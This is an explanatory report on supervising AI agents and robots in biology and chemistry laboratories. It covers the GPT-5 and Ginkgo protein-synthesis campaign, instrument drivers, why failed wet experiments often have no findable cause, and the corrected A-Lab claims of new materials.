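# Overseeing AI agents in laboratory science when failures are hard to diagnose

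## What do AI agents do in a laboratory, and what does a supervisor see?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools. In biology and chemistry laboratories, those tools now include instruments such as incubators, microscopes, plate readers, and liquid handlers, robots that move measured volumes between tubes and the wells of a plate. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment from the results of earlier ones. The idea is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces it to two robots, Adam, which formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s, and Eve, which searched for drug candidates a few years later.

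People still supervise these laboratories by setting the goal, preparing the materials and stepping in when something goes wrong. They can observe more at some stages of an experiment than at others, and an error can enter at any stage. In King's examples, software may translate a sound design wrongly for an instrument, a robot may receive the right command but fail physically, and a correct statistical analysis may answer the wrong question.

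### One plate, from goal to next decision

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robot-run laboratories, announced the results of a campaign, a series of runs in which earlier results guide later ones. They had connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to find cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein without living cells in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the cell machinery released when bacteria are broken open). *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the companies' own paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives enough detail to follow a single 384-well plate through the process.

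People set the goal, which was to make one particular protein at the lowest cost per gram. GPT-5 then designed the plate. It specified 78 mixtures with four copies of each, and the remaining wells held controls, which are samples whose correct result the team knows in advance, and purified protein for calibration. GPT-5 wrote each design as a structured file, and a validation program rejected any file that called for a missing reagent or an impossible volume. Because some designs failed this check, GPT-5 produced twice as many as the team needed. At this stage a supervisor can see almost everything. The file lists the intended contents of every well, and GPT-5 also wrote notebook entries explaining its choices.

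Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5, wrote the protocols, and the company's software converted each plate file into commands for the individual machines. The team divided the work this way so that GPT-5 would explore biochemistry rather than debug robots.

Machines then did the physical work. One dispensed the variable ingredients with sound pulses, others added buffer, DNA and lysate, and robotic arms carried the plate between them and on to an incubator at 30 °C. Staff monitored the laboratory remotely, so at this point they had mostly instrument data. A light reading before incubation confirmed that the lysate and the calibration protein had gone in, but it could not confirm that all 78 mixtures matched the file. Incubation normally lasted 20 hours, but took up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Mishaps at this stage are mundane. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic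 Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) built their tests around an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial, all of which a person had to put right. In *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, Fox and Martens (2026) add clogs, precipitates and contamination, which experienced technicians handle routinely but automated platforms often do not.

A plate reader recorded how brightly each well glowed, and software used the calibration wells to convert brightness into grams of protein per litre. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them and proposed new plates. That part of the cycle took about an hour, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

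In the first three of six rounds, the team gave GPT-5 only the protein yields, so it had no direct way to tell whether a low yield came from a poor recipe or from leaving the plate in the incubator ten hours too long. From the fourth round, the team also gave it raw brightness, control results, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors and actual incubation times.

It could still detect a problem from the data. Early notebook entries reported that the four copies of a mixture gave inconsistent results, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) above 40%. Finding the remedy took people who could handle the liquids. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand at the bench, checking how well they dispensed and whether solids were forming in them. They diluted some and reformulated others, and the median variation per plate fell to 17%.

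### What the campaign achieved

The six rounds covered 480 plates and 29,527 distinct mixtures in six months. The companies publicise larger totals for the whole project, about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. Smith and colleagues report that the best recipe made protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe. Yield rose by 27%, to 3.04 grams per litre.

Those figures come from reactions in 2-millilitre tubes. In the 384-well plates that the robots used for screening, the same recipe yielded 0.29 grams per litre, about a tenth as much, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid. A recipe that works in one vessel can therefore appear to fail in another, even when both reactions were run correctly.

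Staff did much more than load plates. They prepared the lysate, the stock solutions and the calibration protein, and bought new reagents that GPT-5 had suggested. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that protocol improvements and reagent handling required human oversight. Between the third and fourth rounds, staff also changed the DNA template and improved the lysate. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer for data analysis and the paper describing the best earlier recipe. Performance then jumped, but because so many things changed together, no one can tell from the campaign how much of the jump came from the model's reasoning and how much from better lysate. The people who ran the campaign and wrote it up are current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for it.

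The team deliberately chose a protein that made the task easier. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing an optimal experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because a solution is hard both to produce and to verify. The team picked superfolder green fluorescent protein, an engineered jellyfish protein whose green glow gives a fast, clear signal. This removed much of the doubt about measurement that remains in many other experiments. The choice also limits how far the result applies. When the team tried one of its recipes on twelve other proteins, only six reached a yield visible on a standard gel.

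Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 included so many reagents that their total volume exceeded the permitted 20 microlitres. Jiao's story of a model that specified a negative volume of water seems to concern the same plate, which the technicians ran anyway at a slightly larger volume. In the other, GPT-5 wrote code that divided by a million instead of a thousand, so every well contained only glucose and ribose and produced no protein. Both mistakes were in a saved design or a few lines of code, where the team could find them afterwards. The count of two excludes anything that went wrong in the liquids or the machines.

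### Scripts, optimisers and agents

Automation of this kind comes in three forms, which differ in who chooses the next step and when. In scripted automation, a person fixes every step beforehand, and the robot repeats the script whatever the results. In closed-loop optimisation, people set the range of conditions in advance, and an algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next experiment within that range. The usual method is Bayesian optimisation, which *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a good fit when each experiment is expensive. A statistical model predicts the outcomes of untried conditions and how uncertain those predictions are, and a formula picks the next condition by weighing a good expected result against the chance to learn something.

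A language-model agent turns a goal stated in words into plans and tool calls. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes these agents in this way. An agent can look up a paper, ask for a new reagent, repeat a doubtful sample or write a program. GPT-5 made such choices between runs, but other agents make them during a run, while the samples are still on the instrument.

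When a scripted robot departs from its script, something has gone wrong, but an unexpected step by an agent that is free to alter a run may be either a fault or a decision. The supervisor needs the trace (the time-stamped record of commands, readings and decisions) to tell which. Chen and colleagues therefore ask that such systems log the information they used, the tools they called, the constraints they checked and the experiment they finally ran.

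Several published scales rank laboratories by how much of this work they do by themselves. Most borrow from the levels used for self-driving cars; *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* treats the investigator as the "driver" of the laboratory. Tobias and Wahab (2025) set out five levels in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*.

| Level | Name | What the system does | Example |
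|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assisted operation | Helps with defined tasks | Liquid handlers |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Takes over at least one intellectual task, such as drafting a protocol | Aquarium, a workflow planner |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Completes cycles of experiment and interpretation; needs people only for anomalies | Mobile Robot Chemist |
| 4 | High autonomy | Also generates protocols and revises its hypotheses | Adam, Eve |
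| 5 | Full autonomy | Carries out the whole scientific method from a high-level goal | None as of July 2025 |

The OpenAI and Ginkgo system falls between Levels 3 and 4, since GPT-5 revised hypotheses but people wrote the protocols. A level number needs care when given without its scale, because the levels differ between scales. Fox and Martens, for example, use Level 3 for a remotely operated laboratory whose strategy people still direct. A high level also doesn't imply dependable results, and King insists on reporting reliability separately from autonomy.

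At Level 3, routine experiments no longer need the supervisor, who is called in "only for anomalies" that the system could not handle. Many of these will be failures, and the person asked to explain them will not have watched them happen.

### How an agent reaches an instrument

Most laboratory devices come with their own software and don't communicate with each other, so specialists have had to build each connection separately. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification that came from a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. It works with any device that has a programmable interface and with any company's model.

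Its core is a driver, software that sits between the computer and the device. The driver reduces the device's functions to simple read commands, which fetch a value such as the current temperature, and write commands, which set one. The user records facts that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm, in tags, either by writing them in ordinary language or by dictating them to an agent in an interview. The driver uses these tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent that hasn't used the device before reads this file first.

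The agent can then send commands through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting language models to tools), through a command line, or by writing code files. Code files matter for long or fast operations, because a language model reasons too slowly to direct every movement. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude nudged a laser, used a camera to check where the beam had gone, and repeated this until it understood the effect. It then wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser in a single command, with no model reasoning at each step.

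The driver's limits can stop a command that exceeds a permitted range, but they cannot verify that the tube holds the right liquid or that the liquid behaves as expected. Anthropic reports that researchers at the drug company Genentech had to tell Claude that certain errors came from foaming samples, not a software bug.

### A night of measurements in Toronto

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes what a researcher sees while supervising an agent. The agent chose measurements on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies the molecules in it by mass. The task was to find which of six oxidants, each at four doses, made the most of an orange-dye-type compound. People had designed the 28-well plate with the agent's help and prepared it themselves. The researcher worked in an online project room with a conversation window, the design, the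 instrument's status, a display of results and a history log. The room also had one switch that allowed the agent to act and another that stopped it.

The agent could not command the instrument directly. Each request passed through software checks, which refused or deferred 12 requests during 465 tool calls, for example because the queue was full or the researcher had not yet enabled execution. Every refusal included a reason. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The emergency stop was never used, so it remains untested in a real campaign.

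Two wells, B2 and C4, gave no usable data. The agent flagged them as possible failed sample transfers, and chemists who reviewed its work agreed. Liu and colleagues later tested the agent's judgement by replaying the campaign with a simulator, which returned the instrument's stored file for whichever well the agent picked. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with different limits on the number of measurements, and the agent identified the best well every time the limit was eight or more. More replays could not reveal what B2 and C4 should have shown, because the team reran only the software and not the reactions.

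A programmer can usually reproduce a failure by restoring the saved state and rerunning the same inputs, then change one thing at a time until the cause appears. A language model's output may vary between attempts, but its inputs can still be inspected. A wet experiment uses up its samples, and many of its steps are irreversible, so any repeat needs fresh samples, perhaps from another reagent lot, on an instrument that may have drifted. If the failure doesn't recur, the cause may have been in the original samples, and even if it does, the cause may be different this time. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the conditions the software commanded, those the apparatus actually produced and those the instruments observed. A trace can contain a full record of the commands and observations and still miss the conditions the apparatus produced.

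## Why can a failed experiment have no findable cause?

Scientists struggled to explain failed experiments long before AI agents ran any. Much of what they learned comes from replication studies, in which a team repeats an earlier experiment with fresh samples and checks whether the results agree. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) lists a previously unknown effect, natural variability, an uncontrolled variable, poor practice and chance as possible reasons for a mismatch. It adds that researchers generally cannot tell which applies without examining both experiments carefully.

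Even a careful examination may not find the cause of a failed experiment, for five reasons. One symptom can have many causes. Some causes leave no record, and others act only in combination. The test may use up the sample, and the result may arrive weeks after the run, when the conditions that produced it no longer exist.

### Twenty steps, one reading

Suppose a protocol has 20 steps and each works 99% of the time, independently of the others. All 20 steps will work in about 82% of runs (0.99^20), so nearly one run in five contains a fault even though each step is reliable by itself. For 95% of runs to have no faults, each step would have to work about 99.7% of the time.

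Now suppose the final reading is a protein yield and a fault at any step brings it to zero. The zero looks the same whichever step failed. In a failed run, each step has about a 5.5% chance of having gone wrong, slightly more than one in twenty because some failed runs contain two faults. Repeating the whole protocol barely helps locate the fault, because the repeat has an 82% chance of working wherever the first fault was. A success shows only that the fault wasn't permanent.

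Intermediate samples would make the problem much easier to locate. If the team had kept some material from after step 10 and could test it, one test would show whether the problem began in the first or second half of the protocol. At most five such tests would find the step where it began. But few protocols set aside material at every stage, and many intermediate products have no convenient test.

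An experiment can also fail because the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks a drug has a 50% chance of working, and about 18% of runs are faulty. If the drug works, a clean run always shows the effect and a faulty run never does. One negative result then lowers the probability that the drug works to about 15%. If the researcher had good reason to start at 90%, it falls only to 62%, and a faulty run becomes the more likely explanation. Two competent people who start with different estimates can therefore interpret the same failed experiment differently.

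Real steps fail at different rates, and their faults are often linked, since one bad reagent lot spoils every run that uses it. It is also optimistic to assume, as the example does, that someone has a complete list of the steps that matter.

### Causes that nobody recorded

*Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines et al., 2014) describes a disagreement between two laboratories, in Berkeley and Boston, that were studying human breast tissue together. Both broke the tissue into single cells, attached fluorescent labels to molecules on the cell surfaces, and used a machine to sort the cells by their labels, which produces a profile of the cell types present. Their methods looked the same on paper, but they kept getting different profiles, and neither laboratory could reproduce the other's.

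The search took more than a year. It ended when scientists from the two laboratories worked side by side on the same tissue and could watch each other work. One group stirred the tissue vigorously while enzymes dissolved it, and the other rocked it gently for longer. When both groups agitated the samples the same way, their profiles agreed.

A plausible explanation is the enzymes used to free the cells. *Of Mice and Women*, a review of breast stem cell research, explains that these enzymes can also cut off the surface molecules that the labels are meant to find. A cell that has lost these molecules then looks like one that never had them.

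Agitation is an example of tacit knowledge, know-how that people use without stating it, often because they don't realise there is anything to state. Mina Bissell, who led the Berkeley laboratory, had argued a year earlier that cultured cells are so sensitive that a newcomer may miss a change that alters the result, and that even experienced scientists make such changes unknowingly. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *replication backlash* (2013) that if the cells' surroundings matter, scientists should record and publish as much about them as they can.

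Gelman's advice is sound, but it only works for variables that somebody thinks to record. Stirring speed would have taken one line in a methods section, but neither laboratory had a reason to include it until the problem was solved. A robot's log, by contrast, can include the shaker speed whether or not anyone thinks it matters.

How hard a mixture is shaken or stirred also affected results in chemistry. In August 2026, four laboratories, at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, Stanford, Penn State and the University of California, Santa Barbara, published a comparison in Nature Catalysis. They had tested the same rhodium-based catalyst, which helps turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, under a protocol agreed in advance. According to Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026), their yields of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted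 by-product, still differed. The teams reviewed their methods and found a handful of causes, and the difference in shaking or stirring was one of the largest. Further standardisation brought the results closer together, but they still didn't match perfectly.

An unrecorded cause can also produce a false success. The Suzuki coupling is a reaction that joins two carbon rings, normally with palladium as the catalyst. According to *Amine might end palladium's reign over classic cross coupling reaction* (Krämer, 2021), this and related reactions form more than 60% of the carbon–carbon bonds made in medicinal chemistry laboratories. In January 2021, a Chinese team reported in Nature Catalysis that a simple amine, a metal-free organic molecule, could catalyze the reaction instead.

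Many chemists doubted the claim because traces of metal are nearly impossible to exclude from this type of reaction. By 6 March, when the blog post *Organocatalytic Suzuki update* (2021) appeared, an 11-person team from Hungary and Germany had rechecked the procedure and posted its findings. In *Revisiting the amine-catalysed cross-coupling*, Novák, Adamik and colleagues (2021) attributed the reaction to traces of palladium and phosphorus compounds left over from making the amine.

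A second group, from several academic and industrial laboratories, settled the question by isolating the contaminant. *Amine-Catalysed Suzuki–Miyaura-Type Coupling* identifies it as palladium bound to a particular phosphine, which easily survives the amine's purification. Nature Catalysis has since retracted the original paper.

This case was solved quickly because chemists already knew what the hidden ingredient was likely to be, whereas the breast-tissue laboratories had no such lead. Repeating the experiment might never have exposed the error on its own, because anyone who followed the published recipe would probably have made the same contaminated amine and seemed to confirm the discovery.

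### Causes that act only together

*A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019) describes how five research centres funded by the US National Institutes of Health tried to run the same experiment. Every centre received identical frozen cells from a human breast cell line, identical drugs and growth supplements, and a detailed protocol. The centres exposed the cells to eight drugs, most of them cancer drugs, at a range of doses for three days, then estimated the dose of each drug that halved the cells' growth rate. In the first round, their estimates differed by up to 200-fold.

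Niepel and colleagues compared results between centres, hoping to find the causes of irreproducibility, but they could rarely attribute an outlying measurement to a particular technical factor. They found that "most examples of irreproducibility are themselves irreproducible". One centre therefore set the outliers aside and studied the assay itself by varying its parts in controlled experiments.

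Several of the causes the study found depended on the drug. Instead of counting living cells under a microscope, one of the five centres used a common shortcut and measured ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. On a scale from −1 to 1, the shortcut changed the measured maximum effect of the drug neratinib by only 0.03. It changed the result for etoposide by 0.61, most likely because etoposide alters cell size and metabolism, and with them the amount of ATP in each surviving cell. A team that had validated the shortcut on neratinib alone would have missed this problem.

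At another centre, the image-analysis software included dead cells in the living count and counted some cells with several nuclei more than once. These errors particularly affected the results for dasatinib and neratinib at high doses. Position on the plate also affected results, because cells grew unevenly in some regions, often in a pattern that depended on the batch of plates. Genetic differences between cell stocks, which the team had expected to be important, had less effect than how people dispensed and counted the cells.

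A failure caused by a combination of factors can take many experiments to trace. A team with 20 possible causes can test each one separately in 20 experiments, but there are 190 pairs. Testing one factor at a time can also wrongly rule out a factor that does harm only in the presence of another.

Worm research has a similar dispute. Some worms with a mutation in the gene *daf-2* live unusually long. Some groups found that blocking autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their own parts, shortened that extra life, while others found that it lengthened it or made no difference. *Condition-dependent effects of knockdown of autophagy on C. elegans longevity* (2025) suggests that the effect may depend on the version of the mutation and the culture conditions, so the earlier groups may all have run their experiments correctly.

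Niepel and colleagues did get their assay under control. Two years after the first round, a new technical associate with no experience of the assay repeated the measurements with new batches of plates, media and serum. For 90% of that associate's estimates, the standard error was within about 1.5-fold. Across the centres, it was about 2.5-fold, and the largest identifiable source of the remaining error was the ATP shortcut, which one centre still used. The team estimates this kind of care adds about 20% to the cost of a large study.

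The team learned which factors make the assay unreliable in general, and that was enough to fix it. But they still could not say what had gone wrong in most of the measurements that had prompted the investigation. A supervisor who wants to know why one run failed needs an explanation of that specific failure.

### Used-up samples and late results

Many biological measurements destroy the thing they measure. To sort breast cells, a laboratory must first dissolve the tissue, which erases all information about where each cell was. In the protocol that Niepel and colleagues used, the chemicals that prepare cells for counting also kill them. The team therefore used up one plate in every four to count the cells present before adding the drug, so the starting number in the treated wells is an estimate based on a sister plate.

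Causes are also harder to find when experiments are slow. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* lives for about three weeks, so a lifespan experiment can take that long to show whether somebody prepared a dish properly. By the time the last worm dies, the technician may have thrown away the batch of agar it lived on. Testing ten suspected causes one after another would take more than half a year. An AI agent that started a new trial every day would have about 20 more under way before the first one finished, and all of them might share the same fault.

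Contradictory claims about life-extending drugs were common, and in 2013 the US National Institute on Aging set up a programme to test such drugs in three laboratories at once. Gordon Lithgow at the Buck Institute in California, Monica Driscoll at Rutgers University and Patrick Phillips at the University of Oregon led it. They spent the first year making their laboratories alike. Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues (2025) recall in *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* that the three sites bought reagents with the same lot numbers, used the same model of incubator, sterilised their media the same way and agreed on when to call a worm dead.

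One cause was that the laboratories recorded the day of death in slightly different ways, so some of the difference between them had nothing to do with the worms. A shared database with fixed entry forms removed this problem, along with smaller ones such as inconsistent date formats and capitalization in strain names. Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips wrote in a 2017 comment in Nature, quoted in the University of Oregon's *UO's Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast*, that it took "more than a year of pilot experiments" to nearly eliminate systematic differences between the sites. The first full results, announced in the Buck Institute's *Longevity-promoting superstar gets revealed in Caenorhabditis reproducibility project* (2017), covered nearly 100,000 worms and ten chemicals, six of which extended life in at least one strain.

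The three laboratories changed many things in that year, so it is unclear from their success how much each change contributed. Many other differences between laboratories could also have affected the results. *Applying C. elegans to the Industrial Drug Discovery Process to Slow Aging* mentions how a laboratory prepares its media, how it grows the bacteria that the worms eat, and how long the media stand before use, none of which a typical paper reports. Laboratories that standardise all of these at once can resolve a disagreement in their results without learning which difference caused it.

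Some of the variation remained after the fix. Driscoll and colleagues later broke down the variation in lifespan among roughly 230,000 worms. Differences between laboratories accounted for only 2% of it and genetics for 25%. Another 59% was variation between individual worms, which do not all die on the same day even under identical conditions. The remaining 15% or so came from differences between trials, experimenters and, above all, plates within the same laboratory. After more than a decade refining one fairly simple experiment, the researchers suggest air pressure, brief exposure to light and the opening of incubator doors as possible reasons, along with things they "cannot easily measure, or even imagine".

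### Finding causes and counting failures

The best-known replication projects aimed instead to find out how often published results hold up. Two drug companies had alarmed biologists with low figures. Bayer found published data completely in line with its own in 20–25% of 67 projects, and Amgen confirmed 11% of 53 landmark cancer studies. But as *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* points out, neither company revealed which experiments it had repeated, or how.

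The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. In 2021, after eight years, it reported on 50 experiments from 23 of those papers. Where the original papers had reported positive effects, the replications typically found effects 85% smaller. None of the 193 experiments had been described in enough detail in print for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors for more information.

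In 2017 the trade magazine PharmTech reported that two of the project's first five repeats were uninterpretable, because the tumour cells grew too quickly or too slowly for anyone to measure whether the treatment worked. This explains why the repeats were uninterpretable, but not why the cells grew at the wrong rate.

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which reported in 2025, selected experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers that used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity or a maze test for anxiety in rodents. It aimed to have three laboratories repeat each experiment, and the final analysis included 97 valid replications of 47 experiments. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the analysts applied. On average, the original effects were 60% larger than those in the replications.

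Both projects measured disagreement but could seldom explain an individual case, because each compared a new experiment with an old one whose samples were long gone. Nobody could run the two side by side or swap one ingredient at a time. A smaller effect in the repeat might mean that the original was a fluke, that the journal had published the original because its effect was large, or that the second laboratory did something different. The National Academies likewise say that a single failed replication does not conclusively refute the original claim.

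The breast-tissue, worm, drug-response and catalyst teams all identified causes, and the chemists in the Suzuki case found the contaminant. They still had the materials or could make them again, so they could change one condition and watch the result. Most of them also had partners who wanted an answer as much as they did. The work took months or years for a single assay or reaction. A laboratory that runs hundreds of plates cannot do that for every failure, and methods for tracing a cause with less work are a separate subject.

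### What automation removes and what it repeats

Robots avoid some of these problems because they don't have personal ways of stirring, get tired or forget to write things down. In the experience of Niepel and colleagues, dispensing and washing robots reduced the errors that people make in repetitive pipetting. A robot could also place drug doses in a random pattern across a plate, which is impractical by hand. Uneven growth at the plate's edge then adds noise across all doses instead of making one dose look consistently stronger.

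The worm programme is a more direct test, because its three laboratories ran many of the same experiments by hand and by machine. The machine was a flatbed scanner that photographed the dishes every hour, with software that recorded a worm as dead when it stopped moving. *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species reveals assay-specific effects* (Banse, Lucanic and colleagues, 2019) compared about 32,000 worms on scanners with about 71,000 checked by hand.

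For untreated worms, the scanners cut the share of variation due to differences between trials in the same laboratory from 9.3% to 2.5%, but the share due to differences between laboratories rose slightly, from 7.5% to 9.4%. In the experiments with chemicals, the scanners did not reduce the share between trials, which was 2.2% by hand and 2.8% on the scanners.

The scanners also introduced an error. In manual tests, the dye Thioflavin T had been the programme's most reliable compound for extending life. On the scanners, it shortened life in five of six strains and had no effect in the sixth. Banse and colleagues suspected the scanner's lamp, which lit the dishes every 15 minutes and gave off a lot of blue and ultraviolet light. When they fitted a yellow filter and repeated the experiment, the dye extended life in four strains and did no harm in the other two. The light had probably turned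 the dye into something toxic.

No amount of repetition on the unfiltered scanners would have revealed this. All three sites used the same kind of machine, so their agreement did not rule out a shared error. An agent that chose compounds from the scanner data alone would have dropped the programme's best candidate, and the evidence for doing so would have looked excellent. The laboratories found the error because they also had results from a second method, in which people moved the worms by hand and no lamp shone on them.

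Automation also leaves many older problems in place. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures (faults that raise no error message), gradual drift, contamination, sample mix-ups and ambiguous protocols among the things that can still ruin a sound experimental plan. A robot will follow an ambiguous protocol the same way every time, which makes the results consistent even if its interpretation is wrong.

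Like the dye, a second compound, alpha-ketoglutarate, extended the lives of *C. elegans* worms in tests by hand but not on the scanners. The light filter made no difference this time. The compound is acidic and was killing the bacteria that the worms eat, so Banse and colleagues neutralised the acid. The bacteria recovered, but the compound still didn't work on the scanners. The team knew of several other differences between the two methods. For example, worms on the scanners stayed on the same dish, while people moved the others to fresh ones. In 2025, six years later, Driscoll and colleagues still had no explanation.

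## What has gone wrong in laboratories run by robots and AI?

When the lamp in the worm scanners misled researchers, they were still choosing every compound themselves. In a self-driving laboratory, software uses each result to choose the next experiment, so a wrong reading can also change which experiments are run.

The best-known dispute over such readings concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic compounds by heating mixtures of powders. A team led by Gerbrand Ceder and Yan Zeng, working with Google DeepMind, described the lab in Nature in November 2023. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists objected that none of the materials was new. Nature has since published a correction that lowers the count to 36 of 57 targets and rewords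 the claims of novelty.

The argument mixed three problems that had different causes. In some runs, the robots never made the target. The critics argued that in other runs the software misidentified what the robots had made. The paper also presented many compounds as new when chemists had already described them.

### How the A-Lab read its samples

The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how people chose the targets. They started from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, and kept compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. They removed any that appeared in a standard catalogue of known crystals or in two other collections of published chemistry. After further exclusions, such as compounds containing toxic elements, 432 candidates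 remained. Of these, 146 were likely to survive in air, and the team picked those with readily available ingredients.

Several programs ran the laboratory, rather than one AI agent. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients for each target. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and placed it in an X-ray diffractometer.

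A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. To check whether they have identified a sample correctly, chemists use Rietveld refinement. They calculate the pattern that a proposed crystal, or mixture of crystals, would produce, and adjust details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A close match doesn't prove the identification, because different crystals can give nearly the same pattern.

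The A-Lab automated this work in two stages. First, a neural network proposed which compounds were in the sample. The team had trained it on 200 simulated patterns for each candidate compound, with distortions that imitated real measurements. The team had no measured patterns for the targets, so it simulated them from calculated structures. A second program then did the refinement, which it had learned by trial and error, with a reward for bringing the calculated pattern closer to the measured one. According to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, this program was trained on eight patterns, all from samples of a single lithium manganese oxide, and tested on three mixtures of two compounds. This preparation was narrow, given that the targets covered 33 elements.

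The A-Lab stopped working on a target once its software estimated that the target made up more than half of a sample. Otherwise, another algorithm inferred which pairs of ingredients had reacted, stored those reactions in a database and chose a new recipe. A wrong identification could therefore end a search too early or misdirect later ones. The database of 88 reactions includes one in which potassium carbonate and manganese oxide form KMn₃O₆. The A-Lab's critics think this product was probably one or more known layered compounds.

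### Known materials in a new arrangement

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised the first objections on X soon after the paper appeared. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then offered to work with him on a fuller analysis, Chemistry World (2024) reported. They published it in March 2024 as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The group extracted the diffraction data from the plots in the A-Lab's supplement and refitted them. They acknowledged that the extracted data were poorer than the originals and that their own fits were not definitive.

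They examined 43 compounds, including seven that made up less than half of their samples and two that the robots had obtained only with human help. For the 36 that the original paper counted as full successes, they recorded four kinds of error. (These are not the same 36 as in the later correction.)

| Objection | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
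| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Some compounds had several of these errors, and only one had none.

The most common objection is about order. In the predicted crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, fixed positions. They can also share positions at random, as they do in mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for many years. The robots failed to make this compound, so people reground and reheated the product by hand, and the team counted the result as a success. The ordered crystal would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees in the diffraction pattern, and the published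 pattern has no such peak. The measured spacing between the atoms also fits a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample had the intended composition, but in its familiar disordered form.

For some other compounds, X-ray diffraction can barely distinguish the ordered form from the disordered one. One target contained lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony differ by a single electron and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered crystals have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues argued that when a known compound explains the data, there is no reason to infer a new one.

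The problem began with the list of targets. It is hard to calculate the properties of a crystal whose atoms share positions at random, and the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. A well-known disordered material can therefore have an ordered counterpart in the database that looks undiscovered. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's products had identical diffraction patterns. The laboratory had made several variants of one material, and the software treated each change in composition as a new compound. She still considered the approach worthy of a high-level journal, but thought it would suit molecular compounds better, because changing their composition usually alters the crystal in an obvious way.

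The same difficulty has since arisen with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes new materials. According to *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025), MatterGen predicted an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but the sample that chemists made was disordered.

### The reply and the correction

Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with further evidence that, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, supported the claim that the samples had the right ingredients. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but wrote that the team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve by itself. This is a reasonable defence of the rough fits, but it doesn't answer the objection about novelty, because people set the test for a new material and wrote the paper.

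The team later reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirm 36 of the 40 reported successes and class the other four as inconclusive, because X-ray diffraction alone could not establish that the target was present. They removed another compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They explain that by "novel" they meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They have dropped the word from the title, and the supplement now lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

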